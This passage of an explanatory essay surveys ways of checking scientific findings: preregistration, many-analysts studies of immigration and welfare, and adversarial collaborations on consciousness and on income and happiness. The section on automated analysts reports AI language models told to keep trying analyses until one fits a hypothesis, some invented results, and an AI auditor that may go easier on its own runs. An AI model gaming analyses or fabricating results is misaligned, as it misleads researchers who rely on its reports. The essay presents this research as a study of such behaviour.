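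But the physicists would have had much less reason to check an answer that agreed with relativity. If neutrinos really had arrived 60 nanoseconds early and a clock fault had cancelled the difference, OPERA would probably have published a result close to zero without investigating further. The fast oscillator was a fault of this kind. It pushed the result towards the expected value, and the physicists found it only because another fault had pushed the result the other way.

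The OPERA physicists also stopped looking for errors once their result agreed with Einstein, like the investigator of the 1930s who stopped at the accepted value. Their conclusion is more reliable than his because they could make the fault appear and disappear, cosmic-ray data confirmed its size, and detectors with other clocks gave the same result. Independent equipment can reveal a fault that nobody suspects, as long as it doesn't have the same fault.

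### Fixing the method before there are data

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often cannot disguise their results with a secret number, but they can use *preregistration*, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans in a public registry before they see the data. Klein and Roodman note that medical journal editors began to require this of clinical trials because companies and researchers could otherwise repeat a trial until it succeeded and publish only the success. Rival theorists can also register their predictions together, as some consciousness researchers have done.

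A *registered report* keeps the result from influencing a journal's editors and reviewers as well as the researchers. The reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect the data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result.

Positive results become much rarer under these rules. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by late 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe, since psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and run studies large enough to detect the effects nearly every time.

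Scheel and colleagues could not show that the format caused the whole difference. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because the researchers doubted them. But only half of the reports on new questions confirmed their predictions, so replications explain little of the gap. Researchers may also choose a registered report when they are unsure of the answer, because they know the journal will publish the result even if their prediction fails.

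Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments and preventive measures, funded by a US government institute, that were published before and after 2000, when trial registration became standard. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Ordinary care also improved over those years, which makes it harder for a new treatment to beat it.

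Preregistration seems to do less when no journal has promised to publish the results. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but did not report fewer positive results. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 16,000 statistical tests from economics experiments and found that registration reduced the signs of selective reporting only when it included a detailed analysis plan.

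Researchers also depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked the first 27 preregistered papers in the journal *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed the plan completely. Only one of the others disclosed all its changes. A change may well be an improvement, as when OPERA's physicists corrected their result after uncovering it, but readers need to know about it.

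Some critics fear that a fixed plan will discourage exploration, much as the hypotheses in Yanai and Lercher's experiment seemed to keep students from finding the gorilla. Researchers can still explore under a registered report if they label that work as exploratory. In a study by Soderberg and colleagues (2021), 353 researchers compared registered reports with similar ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no clear difference in creativity.

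Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, object that a plan cannot improve a weak theory or make a test relevant to it. The objection applies to shared assumptions, because researchers base the plan on beliefs that reviewers in their field usually hold too. A reviewer reading OPERA's plan in 2008 would have seen a fibre delay that two methods had confirmed to within a nanosecond, and would have had no reason to ask whether the plug was still in place.

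## Immigration and welfare: one dataset analysed by dozens of teams

A team that fixes its method before seeing the result still has to choose one, and another team might choose differently. A reader of a single paper can't tell how much the answer depends on that choice. In a *many-analysts study*, independent teams answer one question from the same data, and the organisers compare their answers. The organisers can also ask the analysts for their opinions beforehand and check whether these predict the results.

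In the first widely known study of this kind, 29 teams tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Their results differed widely, and many readers concluded that the social sciences could not give definite answers. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the study in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* They attributed the differences mainly to an unclear research question, which the teams interpreted in different ways.

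### Seventy-three teams and 1,253 models

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke organised a larger study of the long-disputed question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had suggested that differences in ethnic diversity explain why North American and European welfare systems differ. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke et al., 2022) reports the study's results.

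The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs, health care, housing, a decent standard of living for the old, the same for the unemployed, and smaller differences in income. The organisers supplied answers from 31 countries and up to five surveys between 1985 and 2016. They added two measures of immigration, the percentage of immigrants in each country (the *stock*) and the change in that percentage (the *flow*).

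The 161 researchers who finished the task worked in 73 teams. Most had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. All became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. Each team first reproduced an earlier study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found no effect of immigration. It then designed what it considered the best test of the hypothesis and submitted the plan before running the test, a form of preregistration.

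One team decided after preliminary checks that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's calculations failed to produce an answer. The other 71 teams submitted 1,253 models, each an equation that estimates how support for social policy changes with immigration when other factors stay the same. No two teams produced the same set of numbers. A little more than half of the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, a quarter were clearly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were clearly positive.

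The teams also disagreed about what their results meant. They submitted 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for the stock and the flow. In 54 of these they rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it and in 12 they judged it untestable with these data. The share of a team's estimates that fitted its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences in conclusions, so teams must also have interpreted similar numbers differently.

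### Why the results differed

Breznau and colleagues asked all the researchers about their expertise, their attitude to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis. None of these predicted what a team found. This makes it less likely that the teams' results differed because less skilled researchers made worse choices, or because researchers preferred methods that gave the answer they wanted.

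They then examined every model and listed 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and what kind of equation to use. The decisions they could analyse explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

"Unexplained" is slightly misleading here. A computer given the same data and instructions returns the same number, so the teams' choices must account for all of the differences. The 95% means that Breznau and colleagues could not predict an estimate by adding up the separate effects of a team's choices. This can happen if a choice that raises the estimate in one model lowers it in another.

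The sociologist Per Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the study tested several hypotheses, not one. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for health care, so some of the spread in results was to be expected. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

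Engzell's point applies best to the differences within a team's results. Most teams used all six questions with both measures of immigration, so their average estimates combined much the same questions and measures. Yet the known decisions and characteristics left 82% of the variation between teams unexplained.

### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Before the analysis began, every participant rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau returned to these answers with George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and they report that the researchers' views did predict their results (*Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau, 2026).

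They classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration because more than half of the members had chosen 5 or 6. They classed 9 as anti-immigration because at least one member had chosen 1 or 2, and they classed the other 31 as moderate. After adjusting for team size and for the members' disciplines, statistical skill and experience, they found that the pro-immigration teams' estimates were higher than the anti-immigration teams' by 0.085 on average, enough to move a result from the 16th to the 63rd percentile. If researchers' views made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

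Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to allow for differences between countries and years with a multilevel model
- whether to include all the countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculated that the choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But the calculation is partly circular, because when only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's own result.

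The 2022 analysis tested the effect of researchers' views while holding their choices of model constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect, because the views work through those choices. Likewise, comparing only cooks who used the same amount of salt would hide the effect of their tastes on how salty their soup is. This is a good argument, but it does not fully explain why the two papers disagree, because the 2022 paper also compared the teams' average estimates directly with their attitudes to immigration and found no significant correlation.

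The researchers' predictions influenced their estimates less than their preferences did, if either had any influence. Before they saw the data, 55% expected immigration to reduce support for social policy somewhat. This expectation was almost unrelated to their views on immigration law, and it did not predict their estimates.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl, who had reanalysed the red-card study, also checked this one in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but concluded that the association depended on an error in how Borjas and Breznau had sorted the teams into categories.

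Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's mix of disciplines, which in effect means comparing teams with a similar mix. A team that is the only one in its category can't be compared with any other, so its results have no influence on the estimated effect of researchers' views. Four teams were in this position, and their 80 estimates contradicted the idea that researchers' views affected their results. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as the 2022 paper had done.

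Auspurg and Brüderl also objected that the association appears only after adjusting for discipline. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes them at length, reports their warning that this pattern is rare and often means the model is wrong, unless theory gives a reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau's supplementary materials show the pattern. The gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was 0.05 before any adjustment, which could be due to chance, and 0.10 after adjusting for discipline alone.

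There could be a good reason for this. Suppose sociologists favour immigration more than economists do, but their usual methods give lower estimates. The two effects would partly cancel out, and a researcher would have to compare sociologists with one another to see whether their views affected their estimates. Borjas and Breznau gave this kind of reason in general terms, saying that disciplines differ in their methods and perhaps in their politics, but they did not show that the disciplines in their sample differed in a way that would justify the choice.

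The supplement also offers some support for Borjas and Breznau, who tried two other ways of coding discipline. The gap was 0.068 when they used only the lead researcher's discipline and 0.080 when they used all 28 combinations of disciplines among team members, and both were statistically significant. The first result suggests that the finding does not depend entirely on their original categories. The second is weaker evidence, because with 28 categories for 71 teams, more teams are likely to be the only one in their category.

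In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and said that nothing in the comment required a correction. In a version dated June 2026, they also suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl were biased, because they had checked more than ten studies and found fault with all of them. This is weak evidence of bias, since people who write critical comments usually pick studies they already doubt. The exchange also resembles the bias blind spot, with each side finding bias in the other's work.

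The statistician Andrew Gelman commented on the exchange in a blog post, *The new rule in economics* (2026). Researchers often mark statistically significant results with an asterisk, and a common threshold is a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that large. Borjas and Breznau used a 10% threshold in their paper, which several readers told Gelman is normal in economics, and 20% in a table in their reply. Gelman thought they should simply have said that their data were noisy.

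Nobody disputes the numbers in the 2026 paper, but they are weak evidence that researchers' views shaped their results. Borjas and Breznau themselves described the evidence as exploratory. The effect depends on an adjustment for discipline, and it can disappear when four more teams are included. But a sample with only nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a moderate effect, so Auspurg and Brüderl have not shown that views made no difference. Researchers may also have hidden unpopular opinions, since they knew the organisers would see their answers.

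Supporters of immigration would not necessarily all want the same result. A reader of the post on Auspurg and Brüderl's comment noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

The two sides disagree less about how much the estimates vary than about why. In Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, the researchers' views, disciplines, skills and experience together explained only about 7% of the variation. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right that politics influenced the estimates, it doesn't account for most of the variation.

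### Running every defensible analysis

A single researcher can also examine how much a result depends on analytical choices. In a *multiverse analysis*, she lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results.

The number of possible models grows quickly with each choice. In the immigration study, an analyst could use any of six survey questions and either of two measures of immigration, which makes 12 models. She could use a multilevel model or not, include all the countries or only some, and include the 2016 survey or leave it out. These three choices multiply the number by eight, to 96. If she also had to decide whether to include each of ten other factors, such as a country's unemployment rate, there would be 96 × 1,024 = 98,304 models, any of which she could report in good faith.

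Breznau and colleagues ran a smaller multiverse of 2,304 models for comparison. In it, 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in the estimates, much more than they did in the teams' models. They suggested that a simulation based on one team's way of working leaves out many of the differences between real teams. According to Borjas and Breznau, single choices explained little of the variation in a later simulation, but combinations of choices explained much of the variation that mattered.

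The dispute over researchers' politics shows that even when both sides try many reasonable analyses of the same data, their results can depend on which analyses they choose. Borjas and Breznau combined the options from their own tables into 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect, at the 10% threshold, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl added other ways of coding disciplines and weighting the teams. They ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

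The percentages are therefore not probabilities that a claim is true. Adding ten trivial variants of a favourite model raises the percentage in its favour without adding evidence. A multiverse is more useful for finding the choice that changes the answer, in this case the treatment of disciplines, because researchers can then argue about that choice directly.

### One hundred published studies

The immigration question may be an unusually hard case, because social scientists had already disagreed about it for years. Organisers of many-analysts studies may also pick questions on which they expect teams to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*) by drawing a random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. They selected one claim from each study and gave the original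 data to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original researchers. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion.

The last figure looks worse than the first partly because it requires all five analysts to agree. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with any given claim, all five would agree about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The observed 34% suggests that some claims hold up much better than others. For 80 of the claims, more than half of the analysts agreed with the original conclusion.

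Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues measured them with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 for the originals. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have been too cautious.

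As in the immigration study, expertise made no visible difference, though most analysts rated themselves skilled. The kind of study seemed to matter more. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the studies that only observed people. An experimenter decides in advance what to vary and compare, which leaves later analysts fewer choices.

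These figures may be too favourable to published research. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose data they could not obtain or whose original results they failed to reproduce. The analysts had also received the published paper, which may have drawn them towards its method. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find a different result.

### Automated analysts

Many-analysts studies take months or years to organise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the researchers with AI language models that can write and run code. They gave four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, the same three questions to investigate. One was the red-card question, on which 20 of the 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias. The other two were whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who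 watch more television news have political opinions that fit their ideology more closely.

They also varied the instructions. They gave one group of analysts a neutral prompt, told a second that the hypothesis was plausible, and told a third that it was implausible. They told a fourth to look for supporting results within normal practice, and encouraged a fifth to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. Another AI system, the auditor, checked each report for invented results and faulty methods. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%.

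Even among the analyses that passed, results varied widely. On the television question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Bertran and colleagues had told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, so this spread cannot come from the kind of vagueness that Engzell, Auspurg and Brüderl had blamed.

The share of analysts who supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task, between those told it was implausible and those most strongly encouraged to confirm it. Bertran and colleagues had assigned these instructions themselves, so they could be more confident than Borjas and Breznau about what caused the difference.

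Telling an AI analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. This agrees with the human studies, in which researchers' prior beliefs did not predict their results. But a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for political convictions a researcher has held for years.

The audit caught many of the worst reports and rejected more than half of the runs that sought confirmation. But the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. With the three prompts that did not ask for confirmation, it rejected 3% to 8% of its own runs and 13% to 31% of the other models' runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, but an auditor could also miss mistakes in another system's work that it would make itself.

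### What all the analysts share

Comparing analysts reveals choices on which they differ. A researcher who left out the 2016 survey might not have thought of this as a decision until seeing that others had kept it. Breznau and colleagues note that many analytical decisions are so small that researchers do not notice making them.

Comparing the teams' results cannot reveal an assumption that all the teams share. Nearly all of them assumed that people in 31 countries, over three decades, meant roughly the same thing when they said that the government should provide jobs. If this is false, the results could all be wrong in the same way, and closer agreement would not correct the error. Each team had also begun by reproducing Brady and Finnigan's finding of no effect, and Borjas and Breznau suspect that this is one reason why so many estimates were close to zero.

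The data also limited what the teams could find. Immigration rates vary only by country and year, so with 31 countries and at most five surveys, the teams had no more than 155 combinations of country and year to compare, however many people had answered. They could add other measures of immigration, but they could not get more surveys by changing their models. Similarly, 73 chemists with Priestley's first notes on his new gas could have analysed his figures in many ways, but none could have calculated what happens with four times as much nitric oxide, because he had not yet tried it.

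Some teams doubted an assumption built into the task, that the data could answer the question. One of them checked whether the survey answers were a reliable enough measure, decided they were not and never ran a model. The organisers could count such doubts because they had allowed "not testable" as a conclusion. If they had asked only whether the hypothesis was true, or had averaged the estimates, these teams could not have recorded their objection.

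## Two theories of consciousness: rivals who agree on a test in advance

In the immigration study, the organisers chose the question and data that the teams had to use. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. Each side can object to anything in the design that favours the other, and neither can easily reinterpret its prediction after seeing the results.

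### The Linda problem

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to study a puzzle about probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judged by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues."

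Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to misread in this way. He predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description, which varied by group.

In the first experiment, each participant also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers, a filler question that both sides had used in earlier studies. The average estimate was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for the new wording, so Kahneman seemed to be right. At Hertwig's suggestion, they then dropped the filler question, and the averages were 21 and 22, as he had predicted. At Kahneman's suggestion, they added five filler items and asked people to rank them all before estimating. The error came back, with averages of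 14 and 23.

None of the three had expected this pattern, and Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise. He and Hertwig still disagreed about the explanation, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid the error. FORRT's replication catalogue lists one later attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, which found the error with Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation.

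Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a set of steps. The rivals agree on a question and a first experiment, and if they differ deeply, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least a little, and explains how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes this down, because people may later remember their predictions differently. After seeing the results, each side may propose one more experiment. The arbiter controls the data and can publish them even if one side withdraws.

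They argued that rivals who work this way are more likely to recognise the limits of their own claims than rivals who exchange critical articles. They also called the method new. A few months later they published an *Erratum*, after Edwin Locke told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar in 1988.

### Two theories and three predictions

The largest test of this kind concerns consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. It holds that the brain processes much information unconsciously, and that a sight or sound becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The researchers call this amplification *ignition*.

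Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from features of experience, such as its unity, and asking what kind of physical system could have them. Their answer is a system whose parts influence one another so strongly that the whole cannot be reduced to separate pieces. A quantity called phi measures how irreducible a system is. Supporters think that in humans the system with the highest phi is probably towards the back of the cortex.

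*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the test. The researchers, known as the Cogitate Consortium, included Dehaene, Tononi and several of their allies, and others committed to neither theory. They preregistered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol two years before the results.

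| | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about a picture | Mainly at the back of the cortex, so adding prefrontal signals will not help to identify the picture | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| What happens while the picture stays in view | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears |
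| Which areas synchronise | Areas that respond to faces or objects synchronise with early visual areas throughout | The same areas synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears |

The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, facing left, right or forwards, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to watch for two targets, so most of the pictures required no response, and half belonged to categories irrelevant to the task. A magnetic resonance scanner, which tracks blood flow, recorded 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields, recorded 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. Only researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

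### What the recordings showed

The researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With electrode recordings, it was right more than 95% of the time using signals from the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using prefrontal signals (guessing would score 50%). Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back did not improve its accuracy. Supporters of IIT had predicted this, but it also fits workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding any.

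Workspace theory did worse on finer details. The program could tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes or scans. With MEG it scored 35% on prefrontal signals, against 33% for guessing, and even this may have come from signals that leaked in from the back. The researchers also found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person saw. Participants presumably saw these details, so if the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, the information should have been in the prefrontal cortex.

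IIT passed the agreed test of duration. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. But information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond, or "ignite", both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Of 655 electrodes there, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but none responded both times. The same analysis found the double response in ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly or entirely in visual areas, so the method could detect it. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing second ignition as the most serious problem for the theory, because a person's experience clearly changes when a picture is replaced by a blank screen.

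Neither theory passed the synchrony test as planned. IIT had predicted lasting, high-frequency synchrony between the early visual areas and the face and object areas, but the synchrony was brief and at low frequencies. Workspace theory had predicted that the face and object areas would synchronise with the prefrontal cortex at a particular time, but the planned measure did not find this between electrodes in those areas. A second measure, which the researchers had not planned as the main test, did find it. The electrodes tested IIT less well than workspace theory, because only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

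The scoring was lenient. A theory could often avoid failing if its prediction held for just one feature of the pictures, so the failures are more informative than the passes. The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Each camp wrote its own discussion of the results. Writing for IIT, Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch concluded that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. They accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony.

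Supporters of workspace theory emphasised the results that favoured it. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* stresses that the data confirm ignition after a picture appears, within a predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, although the agreed prediction gave a window of 300 to 500 milliseconds. This was also the half of the prediction that held, as the second ignition was missing. In lecture slides from February, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presents ignition as a key prediction of the theory. This is defensible, because the experiment did not refute ignition at onset, but it suggests that the missing second ignition did not weaken his confidence.

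In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that neuroscientists would find the basis of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that he conceded this bet, which was not about IIT, on stage in New York in June 2023, at the event where the consortium first presented its results.

Zimmer (2025), in the New York Times, quotes two outside researchers on the effects. Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, had seen no sign that the results had affected either theory. Anil Seth of the University of Sussex thought the most one could hope for was that *other* people would change their minds. If Seth is right, the method works mainly by informing people outside the dispute. Hertwig and Kahneman had changed their views more, but they disagreed about one kind of mistake, not theories they had spent decades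 building.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Lau had reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature* in July 2023 and judged that it did not test the theories meaningfully. He posted his review online in August, then helped write an open letter that 124 researchers signed. The letter, published that September, called IIT pseudoscience. The signatories objected that IIT implies plants might be slightly conscious and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims.

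Press coverage was one cause of the letter. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, Megan Peters, whom Lau had mentored, was angry that journalists described IIT as a leading theory when dozens of others exist. Koch thinks the Cogitate results prompted the letter, while Seth told Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* that the letter reflected a field with too many imprecise theories. Both may be right, since the letter came three months after the results but repeated older complaints.

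The two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness? A clash of two paradigms* that the attacks "expose a crisis" in the dominant paradigm, computational functionalism, which holds that consciousness consists in the right kind of information processing. They use Kuhn's vocabulary, but he reserved "crisis" for a community that is losing confidence in its own paradigm. The critics' hostility does not show such a loss of confidence, and Dehaene, for one, seems as confident as before.

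Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, took neither side. They assessed the charge critically, defended researchers' right to propose bold theories in such a difficult field, and hoped the field could learn from the dispute.

"Pseudoscience" seems too strong a word for a theory whose supporters had just published a prediction and seen it fail. But the signatories were right that the failed prediction was not the theory's central claim, and the consortium agreed.

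### What the rivals agreed on and what they protected

Kuhn held that rivals in different paradigms disagree about which problems matter and which standards apply. But the two camps accepted the same pictures, instruments and criteria for failure, and shared the value Kuhn called accuracy. Their joint plan also resembles the translation procedure he sketched, because each camp had to learn what the other expected to see in the same recordings. Kuhn doubted that scientists would do this often, and the consortium took seven years to get from the first plans to publication.

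Their agreement covered only part of each theory. Workspace theory explains what the brain does when information becomes conscious, while IIT begins with what experience is like. Seth told Scientific American that the two may define consciousness differently. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematics of IIT and the computational core of workspace theory are hard to test directly. They therefore tested supporters' claims about particular brain regions, and acknowledged that either camp could change those claims and keep the core of its theory.

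Koch and others had hoped for a test like the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Newton's by measuring how far the sun bent starlight. Einstein's figure followed from his equations, so a different measurement would have counted against the equations. IIT's supporters place consciousness at the back of the cortex partly because of how the neurons there connect, so if a test went against them, they could choose another location without changing phi, the theory's measure of integrated information.

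The consortium borrowed its approach from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists defend a theory's central claims by revising less central ones. It agreed in advance how much each prediction would count, which made it harder for a camp to dismiss a failed prediction as minor.

IIT's prediction about where the brain holds information did not count as critical, because the theory concerns what a network's activity amounts to for the network itself, while a computer program measures what an outsider can read from that activity. But the duration test, which did count, also relied partly on information that outsiders extracted from the recordings, so the exemption looks somewhat arbitrary. It made little difference, because the exempted prediction held.

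Workspace theory gained more from its exemption. Its supporters had predicted that information about the picture would return briefly when the picture disappeared, but the agreement did not make this prediction critical because the information would be hard to detect. The researchers looked for that information in the prefrontal cortex and did not find it. The theory still failed the critical version of the test, which required only a burst of activity.

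### What neither camp tested

Mudrik (2025) notes that many theories of consciousness aim to explain how conscious processes differ from unconscious ones, and that fewer address how one conscious experience differs from another. The Cogitate experiment addressed the less common question, because its participants could see every picture clearly and it compared only their conscious experiences with one another.

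Critics could therefore say that the researchers measured how the brain processes pictures, whether or not this makes anyone conscious of them. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they were looking for failed predictions, and that a faint picture can't be blamed for those. This is a good defence of the results where a prediction failed, but not of those where one succeeded, because activity that lasts as long as a picture may show only that the eyes are still sending signals.

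Both camps also assumed that people experience every detail of a picture for as long as they look at it. Information about a face's direction faded after half a second, which the consortium counted against IIT. It also counted against workspace theory the finding that the prefrontal cortex seemed to lack such details. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people had seen the pictures that did not matter to their task, but not that they kept experiencing a face's direction for a second and a half. The radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without reporting it are a reason for caution about the assumption. If it is false, some of the failed predictions are weaker evidence against the theories.

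Both camps also looked for consciousness in the cortex and tested only vision. Even the consortium's neutral members had no particular reason to doubt what both theories took for granted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the project's most important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories, since several other theories also make the predictions it tested. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who stood by the open letter, told Zimmer something similar.

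Newer projects address some of these gaps. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. Animal experiments could provide the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked. But animals cannot describe what they experience, so the researchers will have to assume more about it.

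Another collaboration tests IIT against predictive processing, which treats perception as the brain's prediction of its own sensory input. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025) divides the theories' predictions into core and auxiliary ones and proposes a numerical measure of how much support each theory gains. The Cogitate researchers had asked for such a measure. According to the Bernstein Network, they were also preparing a second large experiment on their original two theories.

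### Does more money make people happier?

Kahneman took part in another adversarial collaboration late in his life, and this one reconciled the two sides. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income and then levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such levelling in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). In more than a million reports of how people felt at the moment they were asked, happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness. The rise was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

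Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers again as the third party. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) reports that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group rises until an income of about $100,000 and then stops, while in the middle group it rises steadily and in the happiest group it rises faster above $100,000.

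Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about people's recent feelings. Such questions cannot distinguish happy people from very happy ones, so the study had in effect measured unhappiness instead of happiness. Killingsworth had used a finer scale that captured the whole range, but he had looked at the average and missed the unhappy minority.

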